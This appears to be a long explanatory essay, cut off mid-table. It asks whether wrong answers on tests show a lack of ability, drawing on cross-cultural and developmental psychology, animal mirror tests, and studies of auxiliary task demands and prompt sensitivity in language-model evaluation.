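Changing the materials does not always help much. In memory experiments reported in *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking* (Cole, Gay and colleagues, 1971), Kpelle participants heard 20 familiar words and then recalled as many as they could. They averaged 7.0 words on the first attempt and 8.8 on the fifth, a smaller gain than the researchers expected from American results. Showing the objects instead of naming them, or presenting each category together, raised recall only slightly. The researchers may not have found the right form of the task, or the participants may have lacked the skill of memorising lists. A claim of hidden ability needs evidence from some version of the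 task in which people show that ability, because it is always possible that the right form has yet to be tried.

### Tests as shared conventions

Greenfield argues that an ability test depends on conventions shared by the tester and the person tested. They must agree on what counts as a good answer, which the Kpelle and the researchers did not, and on what it means to know something. When Greenfield interviewed Maya girls in Zinacantán, Mexico, about weaving, their families expected mothers to answer for the girls and relatives to answer together. A test that records one person's unaided answers is based on a different view of knowledge.

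Conventions of communication matter most for the form of a question. People normally ask a question because they don't know the answer, but someone asking a test question already knows it. Schoolchildren hear test questions every day, but such questions are odd in most other settings. In societies where adults do not usually ask for children's views, a child who answers may also be breaking a rule of manners.

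Multiple-choice questions are also unusual because most of the material they present is not part of the answer. Greenfield and Carla Childs asked Maya participants with little or no schooling to continue striped patterns. The participants did very well when they placed coloured sticks in a wooden frame. When Childs instead drew the start of a pattern on paper and offered three drawn continuations, there was "mass confusion". Children stacked the papers, turned them round or arranged them in pairs, apparently trying to build something from all of them.

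Greenfield blames the multiple-choice format, and the children's behaviour supports her. But the second version also replaced the sticks with drawings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format. A fairer check would have asked the children to choose among three rows of real sticks.

Many cross-cultural psychologists are more optimistic and think a well-translated test with familiar content and a local tester can work almost anywhere. They also value having one scale for all groups. Even Greenfield expects highly educated people in different countries to share most of the conventions. She also accepts that a test from the dominant culture may show how an immigrant will manage in that culture, even when it measures the person's ability poorly. The dispute is mainly about people with little schooling and what the tester wants to conclude.

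### Conservation and the naughty teddy

Young children are also unfamiliar with test questions, and the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget based much of his theory of development on their answers. In his conservation tasks, an adult shows a child two equal quantities, changes how one looks, and asks whether they are still equal. In the number task, the adult lays out two matching rows of counters and then spreads one row out. Children under about six or seven often say that the longer row has more. Piaget took this to mean that they do not yet understand that rearranging the counters doesn't change how many there are.

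The wording of a task can hide understanding. In Senegal, Greenfield poured water into a taller, thinner beaker and asked unschooled Wolof children, in Wolof, why they *thought* the amount was the same or different. They said nothing. When she asked why the water *was* the same or different, they gave reasons as articulate as those of the children Piaget studied in Geneva. She concluded that they did not separate a thought about the water from the water itself, so a request to explain the thought made no sense to them. Wolof children who attended school could answer either question.

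James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson suspected a different misunderstanding. In the standard task, an adult deliberately rearranges the counters and then repeats a question the child has just answered, so the child might reasonably suppose the adult wants a new answer. In 1974 they published an experiment with children of about four to six in Edinburgh, in which a "naughty" teddy bear appeared to disturb the row by accident. Many more children said the rows were still equal than in the standard task.

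If the children who said "equal" had noticed the change, this result shows that the standard task underestimates some children. Moore suggested in 1986 that they had not noticed. According to a school revision guide, Save My Exams' *Development of Conservation (AQA GCSE Psychology)*, he objected that the teddy distracted them from what happened to the counters. A distracted child would repeat the earlier answer and be right by accident.

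An experimenter can test this explanation by having the teddy take a counter away while it disturbs the row. A child who follows the events and understands number should say that the row has fewer counters, while a distracted child should still say that the rows are equal. Without such a condition, the teddy version may overestimate children's understanding, just as the standard version underestimates it.

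Whether the standard task's pressure belongs in the test also depends on what understanding number means. If it includes keeping to the right answer when appearances or an adult's behaviour suggest another, the pressure is part of the test. But the pressure gets in the way if the aim is only to find out whether the child has the idea at all.

### Mathematics in a language one is still learning

Pupils who are still learning English have a similar difficulty with word problems in mathematics. Psychometricians can detect it in a single question by checking for differential item functioning, which occurs when a question is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. Such a question lacks the measurement invariance that a whole test needs.

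Suppose native English speakers and English learners take the same test, which includes a bare sum and a word problem. A statistician sorts the test-takers into three bands by their scores on the other questions, then compares the two groups' success on the sum and on the word problem within each band.

| Score on the other questions | Native speakers, either question | Learners, bare sum | Learners, word problem |
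|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Middle | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| High | 85% | 85% | 70% |

If 20% of the native speakers are in the low band and 40% are in each of the middle and high bands, 64% of them answer each question correctly. If 50% of the learners are in the low band, 30% in the middle and 20% in the high, 50% of them get the sum right and 35% get the word problem right. The 14-point gap on the sum comes entirely from how the two groups are spread across the bands, since learners do as well on it as native speakers in the same band. The gap on the word problem is 29 points. Within every band, learners score 15 points lower on it than native speakers, and this 15-point difference is the differential item functioning.

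Like Kearns's factor model, this method cannot detect a difficulty that every question shares. If every question were a word problem, the statistician would match learners with native speakers who knew less mathematics, and no question would stand out. Detecting a shared difficulty requires some evidence from outside the test, such as results in the learners' first language.

Another approach is to rewrite the questions. *Accommodations for English Language Learner Students* (Sato, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2010) compared mathematics items in their original and simplified wording. The What Works Clearinghouse (2012), a US government service that reviews education research, based its rating of the study on 2,839 English learners and other students who were not proficient in English language arts, 1,412 of whom got the simplified items. The study also included students who were proficient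 in English. Their results help show whether the new wording removed only the difficulty of the language, which is construct-irrelevant variance in a mathematics test, or also made the mathematics easier.

WestEd, which ran the study, reports that the rewriting did not change the mathematical knowledge tested, and that its effect on scores differed between the groups. Other research suggests that such changes help only a little. The magazine TIE Online describes a meta-analysis of ways to help English learners on mathematics and science tests, which covered 38 tests of effectiveness and 23,999 participants. On average, simplified English did not reliably improve scores. Only English dictionaries and glossaries reliably improved them, and they closed a small part of the gap.

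The results count against assuming that plainer wording would remove most of the gap, but a small effect does not prove that language is unimportant. Pupils taught mathematics in a language they only partly understand may have learned less mathematics, and clearer test questions cannot make up for that. Dictionaries also don't help much if the difficulty lies in long sentences.

### Mirrors, marks and fair comparisons between species

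Researchers cannot give animals spoken instructions, so they have to infer from an animal's behaviour how it understands a test. In the mirror test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970, an experimenter puts a mark where the animal can see it only in a mirror. An animal that uses the mirror to inspect or remove the mark seems to recognise itself. To pass, it must also notice the mark, care about it, and be physically able to respond to it in a visible way.

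Scientific American's *A Tiny Reef Fish Can Recognize Itself in a Mirror* reports that African cichlid fish failed the mirror test. They seemed to explore their reflections but never tried to remove the mark placed on them. They may not recognise themselves, or they may not care about odd spots. The biologist Alex Jordan and his colleagues therefore turned to the cleaner wrasse, which eats parasites off other fish and so has a good reason to notice spots that look like parasites. Although a wrasse has no hands, it can try to remove a mark on its throat by scraping it against a surface.

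Follow-up experiments in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) indicate that wrasse pass the mirror test only when the mark is relevant to their way of life. The wrasse did not scrape themselves when they saw the same mark on another fish, which counts against the objection that the sight of a parasite on any fish makes them scrape. The researchers conclude that scientists must revise either their view of self-awareness in animals or their view of what the mirror test measures.

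Lack of motivation doesn't explain every failure. Quanta Magazine's *A Self-Aware Fish Raises Doubts About a Cognitive Test* (2018) describes an attempt to interest marmosets in the marks on their bodies by using chocolate. They still failed, and some tried to lick the chocolate in the mirror. Those monkeys clearly cared about the mark, so their failure is better evidence against self-recognition than the cichlids' is.

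A species-fair comparison gives each species a version of the task that suits its senses, body and motives. A parasite-like spot for a wrasse can serve the same purpose as a dot on the forehead for a chimpanzee, though the two tests look quite different. The experimenter then has to show, with controls like the second fish, that an animal cannot pass the adapted version without the ability. A comparison with people can also be unfair if they get an explanation and a practice round while the animals get neither, because part of any difference in scores may come from the preparation.

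### Teaching the form before the test

A tester can also teach people the form of a task before testing them, which is called dynamic assessment. *Context-sensitive cognitive and educational testing* (Sternberg, 2017) recommends it as one of several ways to test people from different backgrounds more fairly. Typically the tester gives a test, teaches or offers hints, and tests again, then looks at the second score, the gain, or the number of hints a person needed. In Central Asia, Luria's team similarly helped people with a problem, then watched whether they could solve others like it alone.

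Training subjects before a test may give them the ability being tested. Quanta Magazine reports that some rhesus macaques passed the mirror test after weeks of training with their heads held facing the mirror. The training may have taught them how mirrors work, which let them show an existing ability to recognise themselves. Alternatively, it may have taught them to recognise themselves, or merely to respond to marks.

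With people, a tester can teach the question format without teaching the ability being tested. For example, the tester could teach the Maya children multiple choice by asking which of three cups matches a fourth, before giving them the striped patterns. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that similar groups of children take the pattern test twice. On the second test, children who had no lesson score 25%, those who had the cup lesson score 65%, and those who were also taught about repeating patterns score 70%. The cup lesson added 40 points without showing the children any patterns, so most of them could probably continue patterns before it. If the tester had given only the combined lesson, nobody could tell how much of the 45-point gain came from learning about patterns.

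This works when a tester can teach the form of a question without teaching the ability it tests, which is harder with Luria's syllogisms. A tester could teach a villager to accept the statement about white bears for the sake of argument and answer from the words alone. In Cole and Scribner's view, that would teach him what kind of question it is, but in Luria's view it would teach him much of the reasoning that the question was meant to test.

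## Does a wrong answer show that a language model lacks the ability?

Some of Luria's villagers and Piaget's children probably had abilities that their answers did not show. Linguists describe such gaps using Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, a speaker's internal knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. A tired person who says "the keys to the cabinet is lost" has made a performance error but still knows that "keys" takes "are".

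### From Chomsky to language models

In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) recounts Chomsky's argument that people can produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences only because they apply unconscious rules of grammar. Some linguists have since used Chomsky's distinction between knowing these rules (competence) and using language to dismiss language models. In their view, a model captures patterns of use, so it can't teach linguists anything about competence. Millière considers this dismissal premature because many experiments suggest that models learn some of the hierarchical structure of sentences.

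In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines, arguing that they may need species-fair conditions just as comparisons between animals do. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) extend the argument to comparisons between two models, since a prompt that suits one may keep the other from showing its ability.

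Chomsky defined competence as a kind of knowledge, but whether a language model knows anything is debatable. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, therefore restate his distinction between performance and competence without mentioning knowledge. They define performance as how well a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. By this definition, a pocket calculator with a cracked screen is competent at addition, even though it knows nothing and nobody can read its answers.

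Test results can mislead in both directions, since a student can pass an exam by cheating or fail it because of nerves despite being well prepared. Millière and Rathkopf think that AI researchers look for the equivalent of cheating when a model succeeds, but seldom ask whether a model that failed could have succeeded. They call the assumption that failure always shows a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight", and suspect that it comes from a reasonable wish not to credit machines with human qualities too easily. This is their impression of the field, which they don't support with a survey.

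### Three kinds of auxiliary factor

An auxiliary factor is anything outside the competence itself that lowers performance. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds in language models.

The most familiar reason a model might answer wrongly despite having the ability is an auxiliary task demand, which is something a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a model asked to choose the more grammatical of two numbered sentences has to understand the question and match its choice to a number, as well as recognize which sentence is more grammatical.

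A model may also answer wrongly because it has too little computation available. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which produce each token in a pass with a limited amount of computation. Merrill and Sabharwal show in theoretical work that a transformer cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. A model that writes out its working gets more passes and can use the results of earlier steps in later ones. This helps explain why Verma's length limits had such a large effect on scores.

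One experiment separates the amount of computation a model does from its skill at putting reasoning into words. Geiping and colleagues built a model, Huginn, that can refine its internal state repeatedly before it produces a word. In one test sentence, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of refinement, Huginn gave "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks", but after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. It wrote out no reasoning either time, so the extra computation alone must have made the difference.

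If a model fails because it had too little computation, whether the failure shows a lack of ability depends on which ability is claimed. A model that needs 10,000 tokens of working to solve a problem can solve it, but not instantly, and some users will need an instant answer.

The third kind of factor is interference between mechanisms inside the model. The evidence comes from small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda and colleagues found that a network could develop a general method for these sums but still do badly on new ones because of answers it had memorised earlier. Its scores improved only when further training removed the memorised answers. Millière and Rathkopf give no example of this from a full-sized language model, so it is unclear how many ordinary benchmark failures interference could explain.

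### Two ways to test grammar

Hu and Frank (2024) ran the main experiment on auxiliary demands, reported in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They borrowed the idea from developmental psychology. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the name, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand.

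One of Hu and Frank's tests uses pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the high-demand version, they show the model both sentences in a prompt and ask which is more grammatically correct, 1 or 2. They check which digit the model gives the higher probability, then repeat the question with the sentences swapped. In the low-demand version, they compute the probability that the model gives each whole sentence, without asking a question, and count the model as right if the grammatical sentence is more probable.

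Suppose a model assigns "chair" a probability of 0.02 after "Rachelle had bought that" and "chairs" a probability of 0.0004 (these numbers are invented). The sentences are identical up to the last word, so the model assigns the grammatical one 50 times the probability of the other. The same model might still answer "2" to the explicit question whichever order the sentences appear in, and so score 50%, the same as guessing.

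Hu and Frank ran paired tests like this for four abilities on 13 base models from five families. The models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Ability | Lower-demand test | Higher-demand test | Did the gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning (continuing a pattern of digits) | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Write the answer | Yes (p = 0.009) |
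| Reflective reasoning (resisting a tempting wrong answer) | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers | Write the answer | Not significantly |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Measure the word's probability after the passage | Measure it after a question asking which word comes next | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Grammar | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which sentence is better | Yes (p = 0.046) |

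Models generally did better on the lower-demand tests. For three of the abilities, Hu and Frank measure the gap in log odds. If $p_L$ is a model's accuracy on the lower-demand test and $p_H$ its accuracy on the higher-demand one, the gap is

$$\ln\frac{p_L}{1-p_L} - \ln\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}$$

Suppose a small model scores 80% and 50%, and a larger one scores 95% and 90%. The gap in log odds is 1.39 for the small model and 0.75 for the larger one. Log odds are useful because a gap in percentage points has to shrink as both scores approach 100%, even if the demand matters as much as before. For word prediction, the gap is the difference between the two log probabilities of the correct word.

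The trend has exceptions. The gap stayed roughly flat across model sizes in the Pythia family, which was trained on far less text than the others. On grammar it was also flat in the OLMo family, and models in both families scored close to 50% when asked the explicit question. The grammar trend is also statistically weak, since its p-value of 0.046 would not be significant after correcting for testing four abilities.

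Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B on analogies and word prediction at ten points during its training. It did well on the lower-demand tests earlier in training, while its scores on the higher-demand tests rose more slowly. A researcher who used only the higher-demand tests would have concluded that the abilities appeared later than they did.

For two of the abilities, guessing could produce the same pattern. A model with no ability will sometimes favour the right answer from a short list, but it will almost never write the right answer by luck. The gap would then be large for weak models and would shrink as models improved, even if the written test had not hidden any ability. In one of the reflective problems, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting price for the coat is $3, and the right one is $1.50. Small models slightly favoured the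 right answer over the tempting one, but they favoured odd answers far more than either, which doesn't look like reflection.

The grammar and word prediction results avoid this problem. Guessing gives the right answer half the time in both versions of the grammar test, and the word prediction tests measure the probability of the same word. These two comparisons are therefore better evidence that a question can fail to reveal an ability that a model has.

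In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones using only a model's internal state after reading each sentence. On syntax, the classifier scored 97%, while the models scored 56.1% when asked which sentence was better. Comparing sentence probabilities gave results in between. Training models to follow instructions narrowed the gap between the classifier's scores and the models' answers on grammar, but did little to narrow it on meaning.

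The 97% figure may overstate the models' competence. The classifier learned from labelled examples, so it may find information that the models never use, even though He and colleagues corrected for what it could learn from random numbers. Millière and Rathkopf warn more generally that researchers can decode a feature from a network even when that feature contributes little to what the network does.

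These experiments tested models from before 2025, none with more than 70 billion parameters. He and colleagues tested models with only 7 or 8 billion. If the trends with model size and instruction training continue, asking a large current model which of two sentences is better should lower its score very little. This extrapolation applies only to simple demands, such as answering "1" or "2".

### Nested sentences and unequal preparation

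Unequal preparation can distort comparisons between people and models, as it can between people and animals. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues tested people and models on sentences with clauses inside other clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". The verb "are" must agree with "keys", although "man" and "cabinets" come between them. People did better than the models on the hardest sentences.

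Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2023 that the human participants had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no introduction to the task. He added a few examples to the prompt to give the models some of the same preparation. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the human participants had seen.

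The examples probably showed the models what kind of text to continue. They could also have taught the models something about nesting, just as weeks of practice may have taught macaques about mirrors, but a few sentences are very little to learn a rule of grammar from, and the people had practised too. Lampinen's result removes the support for the claim that those models could not handle nested sentences. It does not show that they process such sentences as people do, and it provides little evidence about later models, which have usually been trained to follow instructions.

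### What having a capability could mean

Competence under ideal conditions is a vague standard unless evaluators specify which conditions are allowed and how often the system must succeed. A single answer cannot show whether a system meets it, and *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls one failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if, under at least one set of conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They do not assume that models have intentions. A model counts as trying to add if addition is the best explanation of its output. They suggest testing this by checking whether the answer changes when, and only when, the sum does. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", it should answer 58 when 23 becomes 24, and still answer 57 when the user asks for "the sum of 23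 and 34". A model told to output 57 whatever the question will also get the original sum right, but it will still answer 57 when 23 becomes 24.

An evaluator applies this definition by asking many questions under several sets of conditions, such as different prompts and ways of choosing each token. The evaluator discards replies that were not attempts to answer, then looks for a set of conditions in which the remaining answers are reliably right. Suppose a base model sees a chemistry question in an invented notation and continues with another question. The evaluator would discard that reply because the model did not try to answer. A wrong answer from a real attempt would count against the model under those conditions, but reliable success in ordinary notation would still establish the capability.

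A model might answer a chemistry question correctly in plain wording but wrongly in the invented notation. Its answer then depends on the notation, which is irrelevant to chemistry. If the test for trying is applied strictly, even the correct answer doesn't count as an attempt. Harding and Sharadin avoid this result by considering only changes the model could encounter where people will use it. If nobody will use the invented notation, the failure has no bearing on the claim about the model's ability.

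Another definition asks only whether a model can succeed at least once in several attempts. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, use it to distinguish a model's accuracy, the chance that one attempt is right, from its capability, which is whether a right answer is among those it can realistically produce. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

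$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model answers a question in a strange format correctly 2% of the time. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 18% in 10 attempts, 87% in 100 and 99.4% in 256. The model almost always fails on a benchmark that allows one attempt, but by this definition it very probably has the capability.

A minimum for $p$ is necessary, because a language model gives almost every possible answer at least a tiny probability. Kim and colleagues treat a question as beyond the model's ability if all 256 attempts fail. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that $p$ is below about 1.2%. Even with this minimum, the definition is too loose for multiple-choice tests, since random choice among four options succeeds at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) adds a higher threshold for reliable success, to separate stable ability from lucky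 guesses.

Repeated attempts vary the randomness in a model's answers, while Harding and Sharadin's method varies the test conditions. A model tested on chemistry questions in the invented notation can therefore count as having the ability under one definition and lacking it under the other. The accuracies below are hypothetical.

| System | Accuracy in plain wording | Accuracy in the notation | Succeeds at least once in 256 attempts at the notation? | Reliably succeeds when it tries, under some conditions? |
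|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows chemistry but cannot read the notation | 95% | 0% | No | Yes |
| Reads the notation but seldom solves the problem | 2% | 2% | Almost certainly | No |
| Chooses one of four options at random | 25% | 25% | Almost certainly | No |

Harding and Sharadin's definition leads to more sensible conclusions here but takes much more work to apply. Repeated attempts are useful for the narrower purpose of finding out whether a model that can read a format succeeds occasionally or never.

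*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two other definitions of capability. Under the first, a model has a capability only relative to a stated set of inputs. The system that cannot read the notation is then capable of chemistry in plain wording but not in the notation, and there is no further question about what it can "really" do. Under the second, a model has a capability if some circuit inside it can do the computation, even if that circuit is inactive. A wrong answer is then very weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, and the small network with its suppressed method for addition would count as capable.

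An evaluator can also report more than one number. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives each model several attempts at each task and records a ceiling (the share of tasks it solves at least once) and a floor (the share it solves every time). Suppose a model attempts ten tasks four times each, and its pass rate falls from 90% to 60% when the tasks' surroundings change. If it now solves six tasks every time and the other four never, the ceiling and floor are both 60%, and it seems to have lost the ability to do some tasks. If it instead solves nine tasks at least once but no task all four times, the ceiling is still 90% and the floor is zero, so it has become unreliable.

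In the paper's tests, all 13 models had lower ceilings on one altered version of the tasks. However, four attempts at a task cannot fully distinguish lost ability from lost reliability. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts at a task will fail all four about 24% of the time, and its ceiling will then leave out a task it can do.

### Can any failure be excused?

The charitable view of failure seems to make claims of ability impossible to refute. Whenever a model fails, a defender can blame some auxiliary demand without saying which one. If a change of wording doesn't help, the defender can suggest a different prompt or more computation. Harding and Sharadin's definition allows this because the model need only succeed under one set of conditions, and no evaluator can try every set. Cole and Gay faced the same problem when the Kpelle recalled few words in every version of the memory task.

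Anyone who defends a model by blaming a wrong answer on a demand of the test has to name that demand and show that it is both genuine and auxiliary. A demand is genuine if it lowers performance, and auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf state these conditions in discussing the grammar test, where the model has to judge sentences explicitly. That demand lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability to track grammar.

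A feature of a test excuses a wrong answer only if it is separate from the ability being tested and also affects the score. Larger numbers lower a model's score on an arithmetic test, but they don't excuse a failure because handling large numbers is part of arithmetic. Hu and Frank similarly distinguish an easier test from a purer one. The colour of the paper is separate from arithmetic, but it excuses a failure only if someone shows that it affects the score.

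An evaluator can check a proposed excuse for a wrong answer by removing the demand that supposedly caused it or by helping the system with that demand. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, supplies correct results for the steps that a task depends on and compares the model's success with and without this help. If reading the invented notation is the obstacle, a correct translation should raise the chemistry score. If the score stays the same, difficulty reading the notation does not explain the wrong answers.

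Each time an evaluator removes a possible obstacle and the model still fails, it becomes less likely that the model has the ability. Suppose that, after a first failure, an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability. If it does, the evaluator thinks the obstacle was the layout (40%), the vocabulary (30%), the length limit (20%) or something nobody has named (10%). The evaluator removes the first three obstacles and the model still fails. The remaining possibilities are that the model has the ability but an unnamed obstacle stopped it, which started at 5%, and that it lacks the ability, which started at 50%. The chance that it has the ability therefore falls to about 9%. Someone who had given the unnamed obstacle 50% from the start would still put that chance at 33%, but would need a reason for giving so much weight to something unidentified.

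This calculation assumes that only one obstacle affected the model. If the model struggled with both the layout and the vocabulary, removing one at a time might change nothing, and the evaluator would have to remove them together. The conclusion that the model lacks the ability is also never certain, because an obstacle the evaluator hasn't identified might have caused the wrong answer. Most claims that something is absent have the same uncertainty, but people can still draw reasonable conclusions after a thorough search.

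It is harder to decide whether a demand is conceptually separate from the ability. Hu and Frank admit that their idea of a task demand is informal. They treat choosing from a list as less demanding than writing an answer, yet West and colleagues found that models often did better when writing answers. Hu and Frank suggest that the difficult wrong options in that study may explain the difference. This is plausible, but researchers could explain any result if they could decide which format was more demanding after seeing the results.

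Millière and Rathkopf suggest looking at causes inside the system, so that a demand matters for a particular system if the failure comes from parts that play no role when the system succeeds. This could help when researchers understand the mechanism, as they do for modular addition, but for most abilities they don't. Researchers also disagree about what an ability includes. In a dispute over analogies between strings of letters, one side regards counting positions in a scrambled alphabet as a separate demand, while the other takes failures on such problems as evidence that models lack general analogical reasoning. An experiment can measure how much counting lowers a model's score, but people still have to decide whether keeping track of an unfamiliar order is part of reasoning by analogy.

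## How much do scores change when only the wording or layout changes?

Evaluators can check fairly easily whether a question's wording or layout lowers a model's score. They reword the prompt or change its layout without changing its meaning, then ask the model again. Prompt sensitivity is the resulting change in the model's answers or scores.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. This sensitivity persisted in larger models, with more solved examples, and after instruction tuning. How well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another, so a comparison in one fixed format can favour a model by accident.

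The 76-point gap is an extreme case from a model that is now old. The model must have scored at least 76% in the better format, so it could do the task. Either the worse format stopped it from answering correctly, or the scorer failed to recognise its correct answers. Researchers disagree about which explanation accounts for most prompt sensitivity.

### Blaming the scorer

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other three were small commercial models from OpenAI and Google. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, option labels (letters or numbers) and requested reply format.

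Hua and colleagues scored the models in two ways. The first was conventional, with log-likelihood scoring for the three multiple-choice benchmarks and rule-based matching for two of the others. In the second, another language model received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's written reply, and judged whether the reply matched the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

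The order of the models became steadier too. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates rank the models identically and −1 when they reverse the order. For $K$ models, where $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.8 (1 − 12/60). For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between templates was 0.30 with log-likelihood scoring and 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA Diamond it was 0.15 with log-likelihood scoring and only 0.50 with the judge, so better scoring did not always produce a stable ranking.

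The multiple-choice comparison changed both the scoring method and whether the model wrote a reply, since only the judge needed one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model write. Several templates also asked for a sentence such as "The answer is B", where the letter comes last. If the scorer compared the probabilities of bare letters at the start of the reply, it used the wrong position, as in the worst of Verma's set-ups. Under both explanations, the fault lies in how evaluators collect answers, as Hua and colleagues argue.

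Their results on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, also support them. The conventional scorer there used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either that scorer or the judge, so a careful rule can do as well as a judge. The judge also reduced the standard deviation for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 14.1 points to 1.8. This model is a smaller relative of the one with the 76-point gap, but the result doesn't directly retest the 2023 finding, which concerned few-shot prompts.

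Three students also marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model per benchmark and each question asked in all twelve templates. Only 73% of the 300 questions got the same verdict under every template. The share was 88% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and 52% on GPQA Diamond.

This measure is strict because one different verdict in twelve breaks the agreement. If each verdict had an independent 2.6% chance of differing from a question's usual one, about 73% of questions would have unanimous verdicts. The measure still shows that some answers changed between right and wrong even when people marked them.

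### Typos, padding and added context

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found more sensitivity with a wider range of changes. It tested two commercial models and six open ones on altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level changes included typos, missing function words such as "of", and extra spaces. Padding put quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt. Other changes added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase, or paraphrased the question.

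The table shows how many percentage points six of the models lost under the most damaging change in each group when the prompt contained no solved examples.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
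| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0 |

These losses are for the worst change in each group, so they are larger than a typical change would cause. Claude lost 6.5 points to runs of extra spaces, but its average loss over the six word-level changes was 3.2. The typos were also heavy, since each word had a 50% chance of getting one. The questions were still answerable, though. A language model checked 2,400 altered questions, covering the four changes most likely to damage the meaning, and found only five that had lost something essential. On a smaller sample, its verdicts agreed with human experts' 94% of the time.

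The losses varied a lot between benchmarks, and GPT-5's 9.3-point loss has a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 17.2. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results are weak evidence of how it performs when it can reason at length. Three kinds of word-level change lowered Claude's score by 2.8 points when it answered directly and by only slightly less, 2.4 points, when it wrote out its reasoning first.

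A single change to the prompt altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. Even a swap of two neighbouring models counts as a change in order, though it leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original ranking. Adding spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, so it mostly moved models by about one place. Padding with quotation marks or blank lines reordered them more, with average correlations of 0.67 and 0.63. Drawing a new sample of questions would also reorder the models somewhat, and the 63% figure doesn't separate that from the effect of the prompt.

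A change in wording can leave a question readable but still alter the task. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied broken words from the prompt into its code, writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number". Names in code have to match exactly, so this result is poor evidence that the model couldn't work out the program.

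### Separating hard questions from unstable answers

A model can lose marks on some questions because they are always too hard for it, and on others because its answer depends on the wording. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by decomposing the variance of the marks. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $D$ be the question and let $P$ be the version of the prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{item variance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt variance}}$$

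The first term measures how much average success differs between questions. The second is each question's variance across prompts, averaged over the questions. Brittleness is the second term's share of the total.

Suppose a test has two questions, each asked in four wordings.

| Question | Right answers | Average mark | Variance across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
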